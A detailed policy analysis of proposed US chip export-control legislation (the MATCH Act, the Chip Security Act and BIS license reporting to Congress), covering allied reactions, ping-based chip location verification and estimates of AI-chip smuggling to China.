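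The second set of limits covers Chinese toolmakers, any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, and the facilities of five companies: the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei. Supporters want to stop companies from buying equipment for an older plant and then moving it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

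The MATCH Act would cover a foreign machine if it contains any amount of controlled American content, or a chip presumably made with American technology. That probably includes every advanced chipmaking tool in the world.

### What changed in committee and afterwards

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 36 to 8 on April 22, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The new text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gave allies more time and officials more discretion.

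| Provision | House bill as introduced | House committee text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| License policy for tools barred countrywide | Denial | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | License, with a policy of denial | License | License, with a policy of denial |
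| Cryogenic etch tools | Named | Not named | Named |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Not named | Named |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years | None |

The committee text covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by referring to an earlier defense act, but it doesn't mention Huawei or Hua Hong, although Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported in April that the redraft left all five companies in the bill. Huawei factories that make advanced chips would still be covered, while a Hua Hong plant making only older types of chip might not be. The committee also dropped a clause that, read literally, could have restricted a European company's factory because the company had a research agreement with SMIC.

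The committee text still bars DUV immersion machines countrywide. It identifies them by an EAR equipment category but removes one of that category's technical limits, apparently to cover older models too.

In June, Baumgartner proposed adding the MATCH Act to the House defense bill. That version, published by the House Rules Committee, kept the 240-day period but directed officials to consult allies when choosing which tools to control. It also allowed officials to send Congress their certifications about allies confidentially.

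The version that negotiators cleared in December would require ASML and other foreign companies to get US permission to service restricted tools, according to Eastland. This resembles the House committee's approach and drops the Senate's policy of denial. The deadline for allies, whether 150 days, 240 or some other number, was not yet public.

### One Dutch machine, from enactment to US jurisdiction

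Suppose Trump signs the defense act on December 21, 2026, and it includes the House committee's timetable. SMIC already has an ASML immersion machine in an advanced factory and wants to buy another.

1. **December 21, 2026.** US officials must start asking the Dutch government for matching controls. Dutch rules still determine whether ASML can ship the new machine and repair the old one.
2. **March 21, 2027 (day 90).** BIS and the State Department finish identifying the tools and factories to control. Both machines are on the list.
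3. **April 20 (day 120).** Officials report to Congress on the talks, including any further incentives the Dutch might need.
4. **August 18 (day 240).** Officials either certify that every allied supplier has matched the US controls or send Congress a list of those that haven't. If the Netherlands is on it, BIS must extend US jurisdiction to ASML's exports.
5. **October 17 (day 300).** This is the last possible deadline if officials use the extension. They can do so only if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward matching controls.

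Once BIS issued its rule, ASML could not send the new machine to SMIC's advanced factory and would need a US license to repair the old one. BIS would also have to write to ASML's chief executive explaining the company's obligations and the penalties. If the Dutch later adopted matching controls, US officials could lift the American ones. If US officials then found that the Dutch had relaxed their controls, they would have 60 days to restore the US controls.

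On the original 150-day timetable, the deadline would fall on May 20, 2027, or August 18 with the extension. A longer wait gives parliaments more time to act but also Chinese companies more time to stockpile machines.

None of the three versions sets a time limit for BIS to issue the rule on foreign tools, so the deadline is weaker than it looks. The Senate bill has a larger gap, because BIS has no duty to act against an ally's exports until officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would "materially undermine" national security. Under the House versions, BIS must act unless officials certify that all allies have matched the controls.

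Even under the House versions, officials would judge whether an ally's different rules had "the same practical effect" as American ones. They could judge leniently, and ECRA would exempt their decisions from most court review. *ChinaTalk*'s "Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?" treats the House and Senate bills as identical in substance, but the differences between them could determine whether BIS ever has to confront an ally.

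### From a servicing ban to a license

Servicing is probably the most disputed part of the bill. American toolmakers already can't service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, while Dutch and Japanese companies can. ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, keep full-time staff in Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without that help.

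That may overstate the effect of a ban. Most of the engineers are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, so Chinese chipmakers could employ them directly. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine regularly needs new lasers, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorized dealers already sell copied parts.

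The committee text is stricter on parts than on repairs. If the Netherlands and Japan did not match US controls, BIS would have to prohibit exports of every covered item from those countries to the listed factories, and a replacement laser would seem to be one. Repairs would need only a license. The text is unclear about how BIS should review those license applications. It requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial in the preceding clause or just a common standard for US and allied officials.

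BIS could therefore approve routine maintenance as part of a deal with the Dutch, or refuse it if talks failed. This change gives US negotiators more leverage than any other in the bill.

### Would a deadline strengthen US negotiators?

BIS can already extend US jurisdiction to foreign tools by rule, but allied governments know that it might not, so they lose little by waiting. With a statutory deadline, American diplomats could tell the Dutch and Japanese governments that Congress had decided and that matching the US rules was the only way to keep control of their own exports. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports tighter controls along these lines, with cooperation first and unilateral action as a last resort.

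Another argument for the bill is fairness to American companies. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, expecting allies to follow, and foreign competitors kept business that American companies had to give up. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) presents the bill as leveling the playing field.

The main objection is that negotiators need to be able to accept less than they ask for. Suppose the Dutch offered to stop selling immersion machines to China but insisted on servicing the old ones without licenses. Today the United States could accept that offer and promise not to apply its own controls to ASML. Under the MATCH Act, it could make that promise only if officials were willing to certify that the Dutch rules had the same practical effect as American ones. US officials could still offer other inducements, and the Senate bill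 calls positive incentives part of "the best and most sustainable path". But the Dutch mainly want the United States to stop claiming authority over Dutch exports, and under the bill they could get that only by complying fully.

The bill would also give an administration less flexibility in talks with Beijing. The administration could still offer China chips that AI OVERWATCH allowed, but it would have much less freedom to offer the tools to make them. Supporters intend this, because selling a machine is harder to undo than selling a batch of chips.

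### What allies did after 2022

After the United States began its current round of chip controls in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands partly followed. In 2023 Japan announced limits on 23 types of chipmaking equipment. It proposed more controls in April 2024 and imposed restrictions on more than a dozen chip-related items in April 2025, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'*. The Netherlands tightened its rules in 2023 and 2024 and now requires licenses for some DUV immersion machines. Neither country has gone as far as the MATCH Act would require.

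No American law set a deadline when the Dutch stopped the 2019 sale, or when both governments later restricted new tools. This counts against the claim that only a statutory threat can get allies to act. The two governments acted under pressure, but they kept control of their own licensing and could tell voters that the decision was theirs.

Years of ordinary diplomacy have achieved much less on servicing. ASML probably still does a good deal of servicing on its high-end machines in China. ChinaTalk describes the work as continuing, and IO+ cites estimates that ASML would lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue under the bill. FDD's brief, however, refers to ASML servicing the machines before April 2024, which suggests that it then stopped. The Netherlands and Japan have had little reason to give up the service income while the American threat was only a possibility, but a deadline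 might well change that.

So far, though, the bill has hardened the Dutch position. The Netherlands has had eight months' warning, and its ministers have spent that time trying to stop the bill. They might respond differently to an enacted law, since defying a law is much riskier than lobbying against a proposal. But their opposition suggests that a public ultimatum makes compliance more embarrassing. The June version's confidential certifications could help, because an ally could tighten its licensing quietly and US officials could accept the result without announcing that the ally had given in. However, the public would find it hard to tell whether the ally had really matched US controls or had been certified leniently.

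### How much the toolmakers depend on China

The companies have less to lose in China than two years ago, but still a great deal. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. IO+ estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion, assuming it lost all its Chinese sales, not only servicing.

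Tokyo Electron's dependence on China has fallen faster. China accounted for 50% of the company's sales in the second quarter of 2024, 34% in the first quarter of 2025 and 27% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nikkei figures cited by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Japan's five largest toolmakers together sold $9.19 billion of equipment in China in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026.

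American companies could lose sales too. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA took in a combined $19 billion from China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

Supporters and opponents of the bill can both cite the decline in sales. Nikkei attributed the Japanese companies' losses to Beijing's promotion of domestic suppliers. That supports the view of John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, that Beijing will eventually push ASML out whatever the Dutch government does. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times blame Japan's export controls for encouraging Beijing to promote domestic suppliers. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, similarly argued in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology.

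The risk probably varies by tool. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the level needed for advanced chips, so new limits on those could mostly shift sales to Chinese manufacturers. But Chinese buyers don't yet have a good substitute for foreign lithography machines. The committee's decision to drop cryogenic etch tools from the named list and keep DUV lithography machines therefore looks sensible.

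Even a complete ban on new machines would not stop production soon, because Chinese factories already have hundreds of DUV machines and make AI chips with them. The bill could slow expansion and, if servicing licenses were hard to get, gradually reduce output. That is a smaller effect than Brian Mast suggested after the April vote, when he said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

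### Reactions in The Hague, Tokyo and Beijing

Dutch ministers went to Washington over the bill twice in a short period before late June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). By mid-November the government had formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on November 25 that the aim was to stop the bill from passing.

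The next day the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He had broad support in the chamber, according to *Kabinet over Match Act* (Metronieuws, 2026). He also complained that Washington was asking allies to restrict tools while letting American companies send China very advanced AI chips. AI OVERWATCH would partly address that complaint by banning exports of the most powerful chips to China, although BIS could still license the H200.

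Sjoerdsma admitted that momentum was now against the government. The Nvidia affair had changed the mood in Washington, and Congress was unlikely to reject an entire defense act over ASML. The Dutch were still trying to separate the bill from the defense act, but they were also preparing for the bill to pass and wanted the European Union to quickly consider how to protect itself from the law. Sjoerdsma noted that the US administration would still have to decide how to apply it, which gives the Dutch a reason to keep negotiating after the bill is signed.

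Japan has been much quieter, and as of April its government had declined to comment publicly, according to Tom's Hardware. Tokyo Electron would face the same deadline as ASML, so the Dutch would be more isolated if Japan decided to match the US rules.

China's commerce ministry objected to Japan's April 2025 controls as an abuse of national security, but Sjoerdsma believed after talks with Chinese ministers that Beijing would not retaliate against the Netherlands if the MATCH Act passed. He said Chinese officials understood that the decision lay with Washington. IO+ reported, however, that under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign company risks severe penalties if it breaks a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore face punishment in China if it stopped repairing SMIC's machines because BIS refused a license.

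## The Chip Security Act: tracking chips and making companies report diversion

AI OVERWATCH and the MATCH Act mainly control sales that companies declare to the government. They do less to stop a middleman from shipping a chip to Shenzhen after a company has legally sold it to a data center in Malaysia. The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking where exported AI chips end up, without changing the performance limits. In its original form, it would also make exporters tell BIS when they learned that a chip had been diverted. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House companion.

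### What the bill would require

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, identifies chips and computers by their EAR categories and sets no performance thresholds of its own. Its coverage would therefore change whenever BIS revised those categories. This avoids fixing a threshold in statute that becomes outdated, as happened with the 1997 computer law, but it also lets BIS narrow the bill's reach by rule.

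Within 180 days of enactment, Commerce would have to require location verification on every covered product before anyone exported it, or transferred it abroad. By the same deadline, it would have to make anyone with an export license or other authorization "promptly report" to the head of BIS on obtaining credible information that a product:

- is not at the location given in the application
- has gone to a different user
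- has suffered tampering or attempted tampering, including efforts to disable or fool the location check

The bill doesn't say how many days "promptly" allows or what makes information credible.

Commerce and the Defense Department would have a year to study further mechanisms and report to Congress. They would examine ways to prevent tampering, to verify what work a chip is doing, and to change how illegally acquired chips function. They would have to estimate the costs, the effect on performance and the risk of new security holes. Commerce would then have two years to impose any mechanism it chose. It would also report to Congress on newer mechanisms every year from the second year after enactment to the fifth. Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user.

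Later drafts gave companies more time and Commerce more discretion. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published a redraft that August that set a one-year deadline but required companies to report diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version on March 26, 2026, and in June Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the House defense act. The table's third column follows his text, which the House Rules Committee published, and the last column follows press accounts from December.

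| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 | NDAA version, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Everything in the advanced-chip categories | Data center products only | Advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| Method | Location verification | Audits, attestations, signal checks or another method | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | Not public |
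| Company reports of diversion | Required | Commerce may require them | Apparently required |
| First report to Congress | One year | 210 days | Not public |
| Waiver | None | Yes, after 30 days' notice to Congress | Not public |

If Trump signed the defense act on December 21, 2026, the Senate bill's requirement would be due by June 19, 2027. The June amendment would instead bring a report on July 19, a proposed rule on September 17 and a final rule by December 21, 2027.

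The June amendment allows four kinds of mechanism. Someone could periodically audit the chips on site. An American company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, could attest that it still controls all its chips. A server could check a chip's location by exchanging signals with it. Or Commerce could approve any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.

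Commerce could vary the method by region and by company, so diplomats could offer lighter checks, without asking Congress, to an ally that agreed to improve its own enforcement.

Commerce could also choose a weak method everywhere. The committee's March text requires reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress.

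The reporting duty changed more. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached an arms-embargoed country or another country that Commerce names. Companies would first get a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. If a licensed buyer in Malaysia sold its servers to an unapproved company in Thailand, the Senate bill would require the exporter to report the sale once it obtained credible information. Under the June text, the exporter might not have to report anything if a check showed that the servers were in Thailand.

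The Senate bill's reporting duty also has a gap, because it binds only companies with a license or other authorization. BIS's November 2026 data center rule narrowed that gap by requiring licenses for more destinations, including the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

Eastland reported that the NDAA version would direct Commerce to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which resembles the June amendment. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the bill would make chipmakers notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. If the final wording matches that summary, Congress has restored the duty that the June text left to Commerce.

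### Locating a chip from signal delay

A signal check, usually called ping-based location verification, measures how long a message takes to travel between a chip and several servers at known places, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains. The server sends a random challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

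maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China. It could be in Singapore, peninsular Malaysia or much of Sumatra. Every extra millisecond of delay in the network or the chip adds 100 km to the maximum distance. Servers in other cities narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each server.

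A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be near the Singapore server unless someone has stolen its key. A slow answer could mean that the chip has moved or only that the network is busy. The method also works less well near China. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the border, so a server beside a data center there would need an answer within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip had moved into China.

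Chips already have the hardware for location verification, and Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signal-based location checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best system would probably combine the two, with only a small number of inspections.

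### How many chips reach China illegally?

Estimates of chip smuggling depend heavily on the method. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024. Those chips would make up 6% of China's capacity for running AI models and 10% of its capacity for training them, though higher-end estimates put the shares at 30% and 40%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

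Paper records give much smaller totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS found 56 chips worth $1.7 million in university purchases between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found $13.4 million of restricted chips routed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia in trade records from 2022 to 2025.

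The university chips averaged about $30,000 each. At that price, the 140,000 chips in Kellerman's estimate would have been worth over $4 billion, about 300 times as much as C4ADS found on the Southeast Asian routes. Some of the difference is because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and smugglers have good reason to leave the names out. The $4.6 billion importer accounts for far more money, but its large import volume doesn't show how many chips went on to China.

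Criminal cases prove that smuggling happens, but not how much. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that a broker in New York pleaded guilty in a case involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over exports of B300 chips, part of the Blackwell generation. According to El Español, US authorities arrested a man on October 1 and accuse him of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. The last two cases are still accusations.

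In October 2026 the security company Lava found 4,724 Nvidia processors, including 374 Blackwell chips, at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. It found them through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. Lava cautioned that an operator elsewhere could route traffic through a Chinese address, and that its finding did not establish any violation.

Another group, UnemploymentLabs, examined the published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of Chinese AI models. A chip's layout leaves a pattern in the random numbers that developers start from, and the patterns in DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and other models matched Blackwell chips. This is strong evidence that the developers used Blackwell chips, but it doesn't show where the chips were. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out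 that the developers could have rented them abroad.

Nvidia says the diversion in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent" and calls smuggling a "nonfactor". But court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators caught, so they set a minimum. The true value of smuggled chips is probably in the billions of dollars, and they could plausibly provide anywhere from under a tenth to more than a third of China's computing power.

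### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known case, involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, has produced many allegations but few public findings. Commerce began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department now leads the investigation, which Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) describes as criminal. Nvidia told reporters that it cut off new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and that Commerce had not blacklisted the company or ordered Nvidia to stop doing business with it (Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*).

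The most serious claims are still allegations. Reuters reported that the executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, had facilitated at least $7.5 billion in shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. The New York Times reported that the case moved from Commerce to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate with US authorities.

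A signal check could have shown whether Megaspeed's chips were in the data centers where it claimed to have them, but not which customers were renting them. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, checking a chip's location requires different methods from checking who uses it or for what purpose.

### Is the technology ready?

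In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

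Nvidia's products support him on the basic point. By December 2025 it had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). Independent experts also told Reuters in 2025 that tracking technology was readily available. It is therefore hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it is still untested against smugglers, who may be able to defeat a system that works for customers who install it willingly.

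### Security, privacy and foreign customers

Other objections are that tracking features could make chips less secure and hurt US sales. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued that mandatory location features would create vulnerabilities in the systems the chips run, including those of allied countries. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Industry executives expect tracking rules to discourage export deals, and trade groups fear that buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers.

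In defense of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, from the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. That overstates the June text, which provides only that nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a change to the hardware, or a mechanism that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. The amendment also leaves Commerce's other powers under ECRA intact, so a later administration could try to require such features by regulation.

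Foreign customers have some reason to worry about stricter controls later. The Senate bill requires a study of ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips, and Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a license before operating. The June amendment requires Commerce to propose flexible arrangements for countries whose laws require data to stay in the country or protect personal information. But BIS could still compile a record of where every covered chip is and who uses it, and a foreign cloud company might not want to share that information with the US government.

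The sponsors' best answer is that tracking could make exports easier. In their bill, they predict "increased flexibility in export controls", and both versions call for Commerce to recommend easier rules for tracked chips. Some sellers would accept tracking on those terms. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, worries about "vilifying an entire region", but said the company would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if it helped customers get approval (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

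The June amendment would let Commerce waive any of the amendment's requirements if tracking made American chips less attractive abroad. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would then have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before the waiver. These conditions are demanding, but Commerce would decide whether it had met them.

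### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the free software already monitors more than 100,000 data center chips. The company also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

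Fleet Intelligence would let a customer prove to BIS inspectors which chips it has and where they are, but it would not automatically alert Nvidia to a theft. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". The announcement does not extend the requirement to other foreign buyers, such as universities. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for a neocloud that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

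The requirement could still make the bill easier to implement, because Commerce could accept Fleet Intelligence as inventory monitoring. The statute would create a legal duty that Nvidia could not drop when public attention faded, and that duty would also apply to AMD and other chip designers.

### Company reports and government inspections

Companies have records that inspectors lack. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte disclosed that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. If China had allowed inspections, an inspector in Shanghai could have found the servers but might not have known who first bought them. An inspector in Malaysia could have discovered that they were missing, but only by choosing to visit that site after they had left. Companies also deal with customers between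 inspections, and a repair request from an unexpected address may be the first sign of diversion.

Automatic checks cover far more chips than BIS could visit. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes smugglers filling a data center with non-functional replica servers before an audit. Automatic checks defeat this trick because a replica can't use a real chip's key to answer a signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators use location data to decide where to send investigators.

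Inspectors can find chips in servers that are switched off in a warehouse or shipping crate, where no signal can reach them. They can also question staff, examine contracts and find out whether the buyer is a real business. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly points out that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow servers or move the missing ones back.

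Above all, an inspector doesn't depend on the seller's honesty. A duty to report "credible information" gives a company some reason not to look for any, because if it finds diversion it could lose a large customer and expose its own failures. The June text is better here if Commerce uses its power to require reports, because a missed location check would then start the process even if no one at the company wanted to investigate.

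## Commerce Department reports to Congress on export licenses

The Chip Security Act would give BIS more information about where exported chips go. Congress also wants to know what BIS has approved, because license applications are confidential and BIS can usually approve them without telling any legislator. In August 2025 Congress ordered BIS to report some of these decisions every year. Fifteen months later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published chip license data, most of which the annual reports would not have included.

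### What Congress could learn before 2025

ECRA has always required Commerce to report to Congress by December 31 on the previous fiscal year. Under section 4824 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the report covers processing times, enforcement, rule changes and the effect of controls on American technology. It needs to include only "a summary of approved license applications to proscribed persons" on sales to restricted buyers. Commerce could meet that requirement with a few totals and without mentioning the applications it refused.

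An older statute required more detail. A 1985 amendment to it, printed in the U.S. Code's *§2413. Annual report* (2014), made Commerce list every license it had approved for "controlled countries", with the license holder, the type of goods and the destination. ECRA repealed most of that statute in 2018, and the summary replaced the list.

For anything more detailed, a committee had to ask. Section 1761(h) of ECRA, which is section 4820(h) of the U.S. Code, sets the terms:

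- Commerce must keep license applications and decisions from the public unless the secretary determines that releasing them is in the national interest.
- Commerce must give the same information to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the senior minority member asks for it.
- The committee and its members may not disclose what companies submitted in confidence unless "the full committee" determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

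Either the commerce secretary or a committee can therefore make license data public. Nothing in the clause requires them to warn the exporter first.

Members of Congress did not always get the license data they requested. In November 2020, Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who was then the senior minority member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, requested the data, with updates every three months. BIS replied six months later with figures for only two companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and sent no more updates.

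McCaul was chairman by January 2023, when he sent a letter threatening to compel answers and attached a log of six requests (McCaul 2023). BIS had not answered two of them and had answered the other four only in part. One reply took almost nine months and was a two-page letter with none of the license data he had requested. The log is a critic's account, but it gives specific dates, and the first request went to the Trump administration and the other five to the Biden administration. Two months later, BIS wrote that it honors requests made in accordance with the statute. By then it had sent him data on early 2022.

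### What Public Law 119-34 requires

The new reporting duty comes from U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which is Public Law 119-34. The House passed it by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent, and Trump signed it on August 19, 2025. Its House sponsors were Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. For each license application it covers, BIS must report:

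- the exporter's name
- a brief description of the item, including its EAR category and the reason for controlling it
- the end user's name and location
- the estimated value
- the decision
- the date of submission

BIS must also give the date, place and result of its end-use checks, along with aggregate statistics. The details required for each application follow McCaul's 2020 letter almost word for word. But the law leaves out three other things McCaul requested: which agencies BIS consulted, how far each dispute was escalated, and copies of the letters in which BIS tells an individual company that it needs a license. The H20 restriction of April 2025 began with such a letter, so Congress would not necessarily learn of a similar move from the annual report.

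According to the law firm Steptoe, the bill's Senate sponsors, Jim Banks and the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, complained when they introduced it of poor transparency about approved licenses, exported products and the reasons for decisions. The law adequately addresses only the first complaint, because BIS has to report an estimated value rather than what the exporter shipped, and it does not have to explain its decisions.

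The reports go to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. Everything in them except the aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure, and no one is required to publish the statistics. BIS must leave out anything that could jeopardize an ongoing investigation, so the reports may omit some of the most suspicious buyers.

The reports cover an application only if the buyer is located in a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, and is on either the Entity List or the Military End-User List, BIS's separate list of organizations it ties to foreign militaries. The Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies doesn't qualify.

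Committee leaders could already request all of this information. The law adds a deadline that applies even if none of them writes a letter, which would have helped McCaul. The law has no expiry date, but the duty is "subject to the availability of appropriations" and there is no penalty for a late report.

The first report was due by August 19, 2026. It is unclear whether BIS delivered it. Most of its contents are confidential, so the committees could have received it without saying so. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that a BIS spokesperson said in November that the agency had given Congress details of approved and rejected applications for the H200 and similar chips. BIS probably provided those details in response to a committee request, since most of the known buyers fall outside the annual report.

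### The November 2026 release

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast published license records for Nvidia and AMD chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868 (about 26%).

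Alibaba had the largest known shortfall. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that it received permission to buy 75,000 of about 950,000 chips requested, while BIS approved everything requested for Tencent, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that Nvidia could sell 75,000 H200s to Alibaba and similar numbers to ByteDance and Tencent. AMD could sell similar numbers to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 to the ride-hailing company DiDi. BIS probably set a ceiling on what one supplier could sell to one customer, since so many of these approvals were at or near 75,000.

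In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the approvals raised doubts about whether Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review". Nvidia replied that the review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions. A ceiling would show that officials were limiting quantities, but it would not resolve McGuire's doubts, because a uniform number suggests that officials paid little attention to what each buyer would do with the chips.

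The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to help make some of these sales.

### Approved, shipped and sold

None of these figures shows how many chips China received. The orders Mathur lists appear in the records as "not shipped". *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

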